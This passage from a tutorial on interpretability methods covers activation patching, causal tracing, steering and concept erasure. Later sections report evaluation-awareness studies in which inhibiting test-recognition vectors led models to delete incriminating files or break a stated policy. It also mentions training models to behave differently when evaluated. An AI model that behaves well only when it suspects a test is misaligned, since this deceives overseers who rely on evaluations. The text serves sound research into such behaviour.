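Here δM is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δB is the change in everything that reaches the same point of the residual stream by another route. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. If the metric is linear there, H is zero and so is the interaction.

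For example, suppose the stream is a single number and the metric is its square, whose second derivative is 2. The stream is 1 in the corrupted run, and in the clean run M adds 1 to it and the bypass adds 3. The metric is then 1 in the corrupted run, 4 after denoising, 16 after noising and 25 in the clean run. The PIE is 3, the NIE is 9 and the interaction is 6, which is M's change times the second derivative times the bypass's change (1 × 2 × 3). If the prompts are so similar that M adds only 0.1 and the bypass only 0.3, the PIE is 0.21, the NIE is 0.27 and the interaction is 0.06. The interaction falls from two thirds of the NIE to about a fifth.

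The same pattern appears when noising and denoising are used to rank a model's heads. A rank correlation of 1 means both methods put the heads in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Task | How the prompts differ | Model | Rank correlation of NIE and PIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect objects | Swapped names | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
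| Gender bias | One gendered word | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Completing a later year | More substantially | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect objects | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect objects | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a later year | More substantially | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Using prompts that are as close as possible can hide components. Noising ranks one head second when the other prompt has three unrelated names, but outside the top 26 when the names are swapped. The swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition have much of the same activity in both runs. Running both directions and reporting the interaction is more informative than choosing prompts that make the interaction small.

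Researchers often test methods on transformers that a compiler has built to carry out a known program, because the correct answer is then certain. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no interaction above 0.00001 for any component or pair of inputs. Success on these networks is weak evidence that a method can handle interactions in trained ones.

### Noise or a second prompt

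A researcher can corrupt a run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, the vectors these tokens start with, instead of writing a second prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared this method to replacing the key tokens with similar ones, as in the Eiffel Tower example. They used denoising throughout.

Zhang and Nanda's results on the indirect object task suggest that noise does more than remove information. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the correct name an average of 0.58 of their attention. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the name movers worked as before but with the names' roles reversed. Under noise, the name movers divided their attention almost equally, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. The researchers then restored the heads that normally steer the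 name movers away from the wrong name. This brought the normalised logit difference to 1.04 after token replacement but only to 0.49 after noise, presumably because the noise was also reaching the name movers by other routes.

Noise also made one head in the first layer appear to harm the model's performance, though earlier evidence showed that the head helps. This head reads the noisy embeddings directly, and under noise it mostly stopped attending to the repeated name. The results also depend on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than usual, the model can still find the right answer, which leaves nothing for patching to restore.

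For these reasons, Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement where a matching prompt exists, and noise only where none does. The choice of tokens to replace also affects the results. When they replaced only the second "John", they missed most of the three name movers. When they instead changed the two names in the first part of the sentence, almost every version of the method found all three.

### Choosing a metric

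Whether a patch looks important can depend on the metric. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but also only from 0.001 to 0.007. A component that always adds 2 would therefore get very different scores on a probability metric depending on what the rest of the network was doing, even though its effect on the logit difference would be 2 in both cases.

Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads in the indirect object task. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant a fall of at least 0.027. Patching one of the two heads lowered the probability by only 0.022, so they did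 not detect it. The logit difference has no such floor, and they detected both heads with it.

Accuracy is even coarser. Suppose the logit difference in the corrupted run is −2.5 and each of three components adds 1 when restored. Restoring only one leaves the answer wrong, so each component scores zero on accuracy, even though restoring all three would make the answer right. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer continuous metrics for finding components and consider accuracy more suitable for checking a finished circuit.

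They trust the logit difference most, partly because it ignores components that raise all names equally. But a patch that simply damages the model can also increase the difference, because a corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer a high logit and the damage lowers it. In the earlier example, the difference was 3.0 in the clean run and −1.0 in the corrupted run. A patch that left the model with no preference between Paris and Rome would bring it to 0 and score 0.25, even if "Paris" had become no more likely. Looking at the two logits separately reveals the problem. Once the model has run, computing several metrics takes almost no extra computation, and a component that scores well on all of them is a safer finding.

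### How the pair of prompts fixes the question

Patching can find only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. If M(a) = M(a′), overwriting one with the other doesn't change the output, however much the model relies on M. The corrupted prompt therefore determines which components an experiment can find.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with its Italian translation finds where the model represents the language. Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark and its location. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" could find what makes the model name a city instead of a country. None of these pairs would find a component that only represents the fact that the sentence is about a place. Ablation might find it, but would not show which of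 the component's functions mattered.

Multiple-choice questions are a more intricate case, because a model has to choose an option and also output that option's letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied how two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, do this. One of their questions describes an object as white, asks for its colour and offers (A) white, (B) grey, (C) black and (D) brown. They made corrupted prompts by swapping either two letters or the contents of two options.

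| Prompt | First two options | Correct colour | Its place in the list | Its letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (A) white, (B) grey | White | First | A |
| Letters swapped | (B) white, (A) grey | White | First | B |
| Contents swapped | (A) grey, (B) white | White | Second | B |

Suppose a component records only the position of the correct option. Swapping the letters leaves its activation unchanged, so patching it will have no effect, but swapping the contents of the options can reveal it. Either swap can reveal a component that records the letter. To find one that records the colour, we would have to change the colour that the question gives the object, since neither swap changes it.

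Wong and colleagues patched the activation at the line break after each option, where a probe could detect whether that option was correct. They copied either the full activation or only its value along the probe's direction. They inserted the copy after the option with the same content or after the option with the same letter, and measured how much of the original answer's logit this restored.

| What they copied | Inserted after the option with | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, contents swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, contents swapped |
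|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe direction | The same content | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Probe direction | The same letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Full activation | The same content | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Full activation | The same letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

When matched by content, this direction has little or no effect in the first row. "White" is the correct option in both runs, so the probe should read nearly the same value after it each time, and copying that value should change little even if the direction influences the answer. The second row is a better test, because the copied value stands for "correct" where the corrupted run had "incorrect", and there the direction clearly affects the answer.

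When the letters were swapped, copying the full activation after "white" to "white" in the corrupted prompt made Llama return to the original letter, so the activation probably carries information about the letter too. When the contents were swapped instead, matching by letter worked badly in Llama and well in Qwen, which suggests that the two models store the options differently.

A probe's high accuracy does not guarantee that patching along its directions will change the answer. A second probe, which read off the correct option's identity, was highly accurate just after the last option, but patching along its directions there had a negligible effect on the answer. The effect became large only at the last token before the answer.

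### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component. Denoising all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts takes 144,000 patched runs, and large models have far more heads and neurons. Attribution patching, a faster method that Neel Nanda described in 2023, replaces the patched runs with an estimate based on slopes.

The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation shows how fast the metric changes as each number in the activation changes. A single backward pass, the calculation that training also uses, gives the gradient for every activation at once. The estimate for denoising is then

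PIE ≈ (M(a) − M(a′)) · gradient of Y with respect to M, in the corrupted run

where the dot means multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the products. For each pair of prompts, this requires two ordinary runs and one backward pass, whatever the number of components. Taking the gradient in the clean run instead gives an estimate of the NIE.

The approximation treats the metric as a straight line between the two activations, so it is good for small changes and worse for large ones. In the example where the metric is the square of the stream, the slope in the corrupted run is 2 and M adds 1 to the stream, so the estimated PIE is 2, while the true value is 3. The slope in the clean run is 10, so the estimated NIE is 10, while the true value is 9. If the changes are a tenth of the size, the estimated PIE is 0.20 and the true value is 0.21, and the estimated NIE is 0.28 and the true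 value is 0.27.

The estimate can also miss the effect entirely. Suppose the metric stays at 0 until the stream exceeds 2, and then rises by 1 for each further unit. If the stream is 1 in the corrupted run and the patch adds 3, the metric rises from 0 to 2. But the slope at 1 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Attention weights can cause the same error, because they hardly respond to small changes when one token already has nearly all the weight.

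Attribution patching is therefore most useful for drawing up a shortlist, which the researcher then checks with exact patching. Checking a random sample of the low-scoring components is also worthwhile, because any that the estimate missed won't be on the shortlist. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used exact patching throughout because they wanted to study the two effects themselves.

### From gender bias to causal tracing

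By 2018, researchers had forced individual neurons on or off in models that generate images. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, date the wider popularity of causal methods to 2020, when Jesse Vig and colleagues used mediation analysis to score neurons and attention heads in language models. Vig's group studied gender bias, using pairs of prompts that differed in a word such as "she" or "he". They found that the NIE and PIE of attention heads were about equal, and they assumed no interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the near-equality to the similarity of the prompts. But they found a rank correlation of 0.603 for gender bias, so the order of the heads can still differ, possibly because many heads have effects so small that slight differences reorder them.

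Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues then used patching to study how a model recalls facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced causal tracing, which adds noise to the tokens of a subject, such as "the Eiffel Tower", and then restores activations from the run without noise. Restoring MLP layers had most of its effect in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues concluded that the model recalls facts about the subject there.

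They supported this with an editing method called ROME, for "rank-one model editing". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies the method to a different type of network, explains how it works. ROME treats one weight matrix W in an MLP layer as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. The key k is the vector that W receives at the subject, and the new value v is a vector that makes the model give the new answer, for example that Emmanuel Macron is the President of England. ROME adds a matrix Δ to W so that (W + Δ)k ≈ v. The simplest such matrix is

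Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

where kᵀ is k written as a row. This matrix adds nothing when the incoming vector is at right angles to k, so unrelated subjects can keep their old values. ROME uses a refinement of this formula that takes account of the keys the layer normally receives.

Meng and colleagues tried such edits at different layers and tokens and found that they worked best at the last token of the subject. At that token, edits to the middle layers carried over best to rephrased prompts and changed other facts the least. This matched the causal tracing results, and the researchers took it as confirmation that these layers store the facts.

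Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which was two to five times as high as the peak from token replacement across the versions they tried. They don't claim that the results with noise are an illusion. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

Two other choices by Meng and colleagues had also made their finding look sharper. The first was to restore several neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring one layer at a time produced only a weak peak. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The second choice was to measure probability rather than the logit difference. With token replacement, the summed effect at the subject's last token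 was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when Zhang and Nanda measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. The original result therefore concerns a group of layers working together, under one type of corruption and one metric.

### Whether tracing shows where to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that where causal tracing locates a fact does not predict where an edit to that fact will work. They also point out that a successful edit at the traced location doesn't show that edits succeed in proportion to the strength of the tracing effect, that editing this location is necessary, or that no other location would be better.

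The finding is compatible with the earlier results of Meng and colleagues. Tracing effects and editing success may both be highest in the middle layers when averaged over many facts. But if tracing peaks in layer 8 for one fact and in layer 20 for another, it doesn't follow that we should edit each fact at its own peak.

Causal tracing tests whether an existing activation can restore the original answer after noise has removed the subject, whereas editing tests whether a new vector can produce a new answer while the subject is intact. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, edits in several layers might all place the new information where later heads will read it. Causal tracing is therefore defensible as evidence about which activations mediate the original answer, but showing that the fact is stored in the traced layer and has to be changed there requires other evidence.

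*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) disputes that the edits change facts at all. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to give the capital of Canada as Rome instead of Ottawa, the model completed the edited sentence as intended. But across the test set, the edits were much less successful when the researchers reversed the relation or used a synonym than when they tested the edited sentence. ROME could also alter completions that are not facts about a subject in the usual sense, such as replacing "dentist" with "lawyer" in a sentence about toothache, or "are" with "is" after a plural subject. The paper concludes that ROME edits associations between particular words. It also reports that many factual prompts do not show the tracing pattern that Meng and colleagues described.

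Editing research has continued to use causal tracing to choose layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) tests ROME and three later editing methods on a transformer with only two layers. It finds higher tracing scores for the first MLP layer than for the second, so it edits the first. Given Hase and colleagues' findings, trying the edits in both layers would be a more direct way to choose.

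## Adding or removing the representation of a concept

Patching replaces everything that an activation represents, but many questions about models concern a single concept, such as whether a request is harmful or whether a conversation is a test. Networks often seem to represent a concept as a direction, meaning a pattern across the numbers in an activation. To test whether a model uses the concept, researchers change the model's activations along that direction without changing them in perpendicular directions.

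### What a probe shows

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation h by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs "yes" if the sum, w · h, is greater than a threshold t. Researchers fit the weights w and the threshold to labelled examples, then measure the probe's accuracy on new ones.

A probe's high accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation predicts the concept. Attention heads and neurons also begin by taking weighted sums, so a later component could easily use the same information. The probe can't show whether any component does, because the input is a common cause of the activation and the output.

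The labelled examples may also differ in something besides the concept. If every test prompt in the data is a maths problem and every ordinary prompt is small talk, a probe trained to recognise test prompts can be perfectly accurate by detecting maths instead.

### Erasing a concept

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses a concept is to remove it. Let u be a vector of length 1 that points along the probe's weights. Subtracting the part of the activation that lies along u gives

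h′ = h − (h · u)u

For example, if h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then h · u = 2 and h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The new activation is at right angles to u, so this probe's total is now 0 for every input.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. Both are 1 on favourable film reviews and −1 on unfavourable ones, and later layers compute a score by doubling the first number. Three different probes are then perfectly accurate.

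| Probe weights | Favourable review after erasure | Score (2 without erasure) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Erasing the second probe's direction doesn't change the score, because no later layer uses that direction to compute it. Erasing the third probe's direction lowers the score but also removes the second number, which the network might need for another task.

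A new probe can often recover a concept after one erasure, as the second row suggests, so in 2020 Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the process. They trained a probe, erased its direction, trained another probe on what was left, and continued until no linear probe did better than guessing.

Yanai Elazar and colleagues used this procedure in a method they called amnesic probing (2021). They erased grammatical properties from BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and measured how much worse its predictions became. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions. Probes could read both parts of speech and phrase boundaries, but erasing parts of speech damaged the predictions much more than the control did, while erasing phrase boundaries hardly damaged them. Across the properties they tried, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much the model's predictions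 depended on the property.

In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues replaced the repeated training with a formula, LEACE. They proved that a linear probe trained in the usual way can learn nothing about a concept if and only if the average activation is the same whether or not the concept is present. LEACE makes these averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible.

This guarantee covers only linear probes. For example, if a number is 1 or −1 for verbs and 0 for nouns, its average can be 0 for both, but an MLP layer could still use its absolute value to tell them apart. Later layers may also recover the concept from other tokens. So if erasure has no effect, either the model doesn't use the concept or it uses a copy that survived. If erasure has an effect, the model relied on something along that direction, which could be the concept or something correlated with it in the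 data.

### Steering with a vector

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. The usual recipe is

v = (average of h with the concept) − (average of h without it)
h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength. A positive α adds the concept. A negative α inhibits it, which is different from erasing it. Suppose that the component of the activation along a "test" direction averages 2 on test prompts and 0.5 on ordinary prompts.

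| Intervention | Test prompts | Ordinary prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Erase the direction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract 2 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Subtract 4 | −2 | −3.5 | 1.5 |

Subtraction shifts the representations of both kinds of prompt by the same amount, so a probe with a lower threshold could still tell them apart. If the network responds only when the component is above 1, subtracting 2 works as well as erasure, but if it responds to the difference between the two kinds of prompt, subtraction may have no effect.

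If adding a vector changes the model's behaviour, something in the later layers responds to that vector, but the concept may still have little influence when nobody is steering. Suppose that each unit along the "test" direction changes some logit difference by 0.1. The two kinds of prompt naturally differ by 1.5 units, which changes the logit difference by only 0.15, but a researcher who adds 30 units changes it by 3. Removing the concept is a better test of what it ordinarily contributes, though removal can miss a concept that has a second copy, just as noising misses one input of an OR gate.

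### Separating the concept from the disturbance

Almost any large change to a model's activations will change its output. Researchers therefore compare the concept vector with other vectors that should have no effect, at several strengths, and check whether the model can still do unrelated tasks. In this invented example, a researcher adds a "favourable" vector while a model classifies unfavourable film reviews. The middle three columns show how often the model calls these reviews favourable.

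| Strength | "Favourable" vector | Random vector | "Weather" vector | Correct answers to sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 95% |
| 1 | 20% | 4% | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 60% | 5% | 8% | 93% |
| 4 | 75% | 20% | 42% | 60% |
| 8 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 2% |

The result at strength 2 is good evidence that the vector's direction matters. At strength 4 the effect looks larger, but the weather vector also produces much of it, and the model starts to get sums wrong. A researcher who tested only strength 4 and compared the result only with a random vector would overestimate the concept's effect.

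A random vector is a fairly weak control. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues computed vectors of 5,376 numbers each for 500 concepts. Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors point the same way, and is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. For random vectors of this size, it has a standard deviation of about 0.014. For the concept vectors it was 0.28, about twenty times as large. Concept vectors evidently share some directions, which the network may well use, so a vector for an unrelated concept is a harder test than a random one.

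Strengths are hard to compare between studies because the vectors are scaled differently. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) first scales each vector to length 1. Macar, Yang and colleagues mostly multiplied the raw vector by 4. The raw vectors had an average length of 4,664, so this moved the activation by about 18,700 on average. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets the strength relative to the length of the activation at that position, which makes it easier to see how large the disturbance is.

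Some researchers discard garbled outputs before counting. This can bias the result, because steering affects which outputs are garbled. If steering mainly garbles longer and more careful answers, the remaining answers will be less careful on average, even if the concept had no effect on care.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so harmfulness and refusal nearly always occur together. A direction that separates refused requests from accepted ones could therefore represent either. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to change the two separately in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

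The harmfulness vector was the average activation for harmful instructions minus the average for harmless ones, at the last token of the user's instruction. The refusal vector was the average for refused instructions minus the average for accepted ones, at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. In Llama 2 the two vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

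Both vectors could make a model refuse harmless instructions. In Llama 3, at the best layer for each, the harmfulness vector caused refusal 94 per cent of the time and the refusal vector 100 per cent. In the other two models, the harmfulness vector was much less effective than the refusal vector. The harmfulness vector could therefore have been a weaker version of the refusal vector, despite the low similarity between them.

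To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues added a question after the instruction, asking whether the instruction could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. The table shows what different accounts of the harmfulness vector predict for a harmless instruction.

| What the harmfulness vector does | Response to the instruction alone | Answer to the question about harm |
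|---|---|---|
| Makes the model treat the request as harmful | Refusal | "Certainly" |
| Promotes refusal and words like "No" | Refusal | "No" |
| Promotes words of agreement | Acceptance | "Certainly" |

Without steering, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness vector changed many of these answers to "Certainly", so only the first account fits both results. Other wordings of the question gave similar results. Adding the refusal vector generally left the answer at "No", but this is weaker evidence about what the refusal vector represents, because the model already answered "No" without it.

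Another weakness of the comparison is that Zhao and colleagues added the two vectors to different tokens. They added the harmfulness vector only to the tokens before the question. The refusal vector had almost no effect on this task when they added it only there, so they added it to the entire prompt, including the tokens just before the answer. Some of the difference in effects may therefore come from where they added the vectors rather than from the vectors' directions. Testing each vector in both places would separate these explanations, but they don't report adding the harmfulness vector to the entire prompt.

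Zhao and colleagues also report no results with random vectors for this task. General disruption could change some answers from "No" to "Certainly", though it would be unlikely to also produce refusals in 94 per cent of ordinary cases. They had to adapt the question to each model because small models sometimes ignored it and responded to the instruction instead. They call the study an existence proof that the two concepts can be separate, and leave open whether this holds in larger models.

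### Whether recognising a test causes good conduct

Before releasing a model, developers put it in staged situations where it could misbehave. Models increasingly remark that these situations look like tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and models that do so also tend to behave well. If they behave well because they recognise the test, the results are weak evidence of how they will behave in real use. But an obvious temptation in the scenario might instead cause both the remark and the good behaviour, without either affecting the other.

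Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for awareness of being evaluated in the activations of six open-weight models. They computed a direction from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each model's best layer, in more than 70 per cent of random pairings of a benchmark prompt with a real user's message, the benchmark prompt lies closer to the evaluation end of this direction. Some of this separation may reflect differences in style between chat messages and benchmark prompts.

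Another model rated from 0 to 3 how clearly each response showed awareness of being tested. The evaluation direction barely predicted these ratings, with a rank correlation of at most 0.19 across all models and layers. However, nearly all the ratings were 0, which limits how high the correlation can be. In Olmo3-32B, 6.1 per cent of responses were rated above 0, so even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.41. In the Nemotron model, only 0.17 per cent were, which lowers the limit to about 0.07. Random directions are a fairer standard, and in four of the six models their best correlation was higher than the evaluation direction's.

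Yet steering towards "evaluator" raised the average rating by between 0.2 and 1.5 points in the steered models. The longest steering vectors were as long as an average activation, and at some settings Qwen3-32B returned empty responses. Later layers can evidently turn this direction into remarks about tests, but there is little evidence that natural variation along it determines which responses contain such remarks.

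Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used steering to study how a model behaves as well as what it says. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes 100 staged scenarios, some of which gave the model a chance to delete evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 commented on being tested more than 80 per cent of the time and never misbehaved, whereas its predecessor, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of scenarios.

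The researchers then inhibited 14 vectors, one at a time, at every token. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many directions, of which only a few are active at once. The researchers had labeled these features with phrases such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

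Inhibiting any of the 14 features made the model remark on the test less often. Inhibiting some of them also led to misconduct, usually in 5 per cent of scenarios or fewer and at most in 8 or 9 per cent. As a control, the researchers inhibited ten random features of the same length, which reduced the remarks by less and caused no misconduct.

This is evidence against the idea that any disturbance of this size causes misconduct, but there were only ten controls. If a quarter of all random features could cause misconduct, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance that none of the ten did. The controls also don't match the four vectors from pairs of prompts, because the researchers had not standardised the lengths of those vectors.

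One of two other explanations Anthropic discusses is that the steering impaired the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether to do so, which is unusual for a model that misbehaves without steering. But in another, it wrote that using certain data would violate the stated policy and then used the data, so it could still recognise the rule.

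The other explanation is that the vectors represent good conduct as well as tests. Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the pairs of prompts nor the features seem to refer to ethics, but cannot rule it out. Inhibiting a feature labelled "Fake or suspicious content" might also make a model less suspicious of the people in the scenario, which could lead to misconduct even if recognising the test had no effect on the model's behaviour.

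The effect also depended on the scenario. Misconduct rose from zero to a few per cent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive, and in some cases misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4.

To see whether the features affect behaviour without steering, the researchers took 1,000 responses from this earlier version. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the features' natural activations predicted misconduct weakly, but better than chance. This is evidence that the features play a small role in ordinary behaviour, but it is an association across prompts, so some other property of the prompts could explain it.

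In 2026, Anthropic followed the analysis in its *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* for Claude Opus 4.6, but used better-matched controls. The control vectors came from pairs of similar sentences with no bearing on conduct, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". The researchers set the strength at 0.1 times the average length of an activation in the middle layer, which was roughly the most they could use before the model's outputs became strange.

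In conversations where another model tried to provoke misconduct, only one of four evaluation vectors had a clear effect. That vector was derived from two sentences, one describing the assistant as "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and the other describing it as having a conversation with a user. Inhibiting the vector moderately increased misconduct, mostly cooperation with harmful requests and instructions. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. Since those three vectors also represent being tested or fiction, the effect may come from something particular to this pair of sentences.

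Inhibiting the vectors did not significantly change the model's scores on two sets of biology questions. The researchers ran this test to see whether the model was hiding its abilities, but the result is also evidence that the steering did not cause general damage to the model.

In scenarios about sabotage, blackmail and framing someone for a crime, misconduct stayed near zero, even where remarks about tests became much rarer. This could mean that the model's good conduct there doesn't depend on recognising a test, or that the steering didn't remove the recognition. To check, the researchers used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. Its descriptions showed signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in most blackmail scenarios without steering, and the rate was still fairly high with steering. This method may overestimate the rate, because the researchers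 counted a response if the oracle's description of any of 50 tokens mentioned a test. If 2 per cent of the descriptions mentioned a test wrongly, independently of one another, the researchers would count 64 per cent of responses without awareness.

Even if inhibiting awareness of being tested causes misconduct, the model might not behave worse in real use. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 may recognise attempts at misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested, and that it would do the same with real users. If so, steering removed a safeguard that also works outside tests.

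Researchers could judge such experiments more confidently if they knew in advance how a model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training several models to behave differently under evaluation. Researchers can check whether steering such a model brings back the behaviour it was trained to show outside tests.

### Whether a model's report depends on its state

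A model's answer to a question about what it is "thinking" may depend on its internal state. But the prompt affects both the state and the answer, and the model could also be imitating the many descriptions of human thoughts in its training data. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic separated these possibilities in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) by changing the state while keeping the prompt the same.

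Concept injection is a form of steering. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model processed the question and replied, he added one of the vectors to the model's activations.

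At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's released models never claimed to detect one. Both conditions used the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain the difference.

Several explanations remain that don't involve any ability to report internal states, and Lindsey tested some of them:

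- The vectors might make the model say "yes" more often, for example by making it less certain of its answer. He injected the same vectors during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and it did not say "yes" more often.
- The vector might make the model want to mention the word, so that it claims a detection as an excuse. He changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept it liked. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18 per cent of 50 trials.
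- Any disturbance might have the same effect. Random vectors had none until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength he normally used. Even then, the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

Explaining the experiment in the prompt also seems to matter. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

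A model might also infer the concept from its own words after the vector has influenced them. Lindsey counted only cases where the model reported an injection before naming the concept, but the vector was still active while the model wrote. The experiments in *Latent Introspection* (2026) rule out this explanation more firmly, because the model writes no tokens while the vector is active. It can detect the injection only through what remains in its activations from earlier tokens.

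Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on large open models and found that they could often detect that something was abnormal without reliably identifying the injected concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple", and came after fewer tokens than correct ones. This suggests a mechanism that responds to unusual activations whatever they represent. Some of Lindsey's results also fit this explanation. Subtracting a concept vector worked about as well as adding one, at a suitable strength, although it isn't clear what concept a subtracted vector would represent. One version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes reported injections when there were none, most often naming "apple" and "elephant".

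*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* asked three models which of ten positions in the text had received an injection, and all three did better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. A tendency to say "yes" can't explain this, because it wouldn't help a model pick the right position. The concept words alone can't explain it either, since accuracy stayed low when the researchers wrote them into the text instead of injecting the vectors. But a model could still find the position by detecting that the activation there was unusually large, without representing which concept was injected.

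Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to an ordinary use of internal states. He made the model appear to have replied with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. The model normally said it was an accident. If he injected the "bread" vector at tokens before the reply, the model more often said it had meant to say the word. Injecting the vector afterwards, during the question, had no similar effect. The answer therefore depends partly on activations from before the reply, not only on how well the word fits the visible text. These activations may just record which words were likely to come next, rather than represent an intention in any strong sense.

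Training has a large effect on these abilities. Lindsey tested models that had not gone through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. None of them named injected concepts more often than it reported injections that hadn't happened. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also finds detection strongest in post-trained models that answer as an assistant. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a model with 7 billion weights learned to report injected concepts and also identified "volcano", which was not in its training examples.

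These results show that some reports depend on an injected state. It is less certain that ordinary reports depend on ordinary states in the same way, since models don't encounter injections in normal use. A model trained to detect injections may learn to recognize them without getting better at reporting anything else. Even in a successful trial, the experiment supports only the model's claim that it detected an injection and its name for the concept. The model may have made up any further details, such as Opus 4.1's description of an injected thought as "overly intense".

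## Finding and testing a circuit

Patching or steering at one place in a network can show that it affects the output, but not how the effect travels through the network. To find that out, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they claim produces a behaviour. They test the claim by ablating everything else (replacing its activations with zeros, averages or values from another prompt) and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

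### Path patching

Overwriting an attention head changes everything downstream of it, so the result combines all the routes by which the head affects the output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to measure one route at a time. To find how a head h directly affects a later component r:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted one, and store all the activations.
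2. Run the original prompt again. Overwrite h with its corrupted activation and freeze every other attention head at its original activation. Recompute the MLP layers as usual.
3. Record the input that r would receive in this run.
4. Run the original prompt a final time, overwriting only r's input with the recorded value. Let the model compute everything after r as usual.
5. Measure the change in the metric, and average it over many pairs of prompts.

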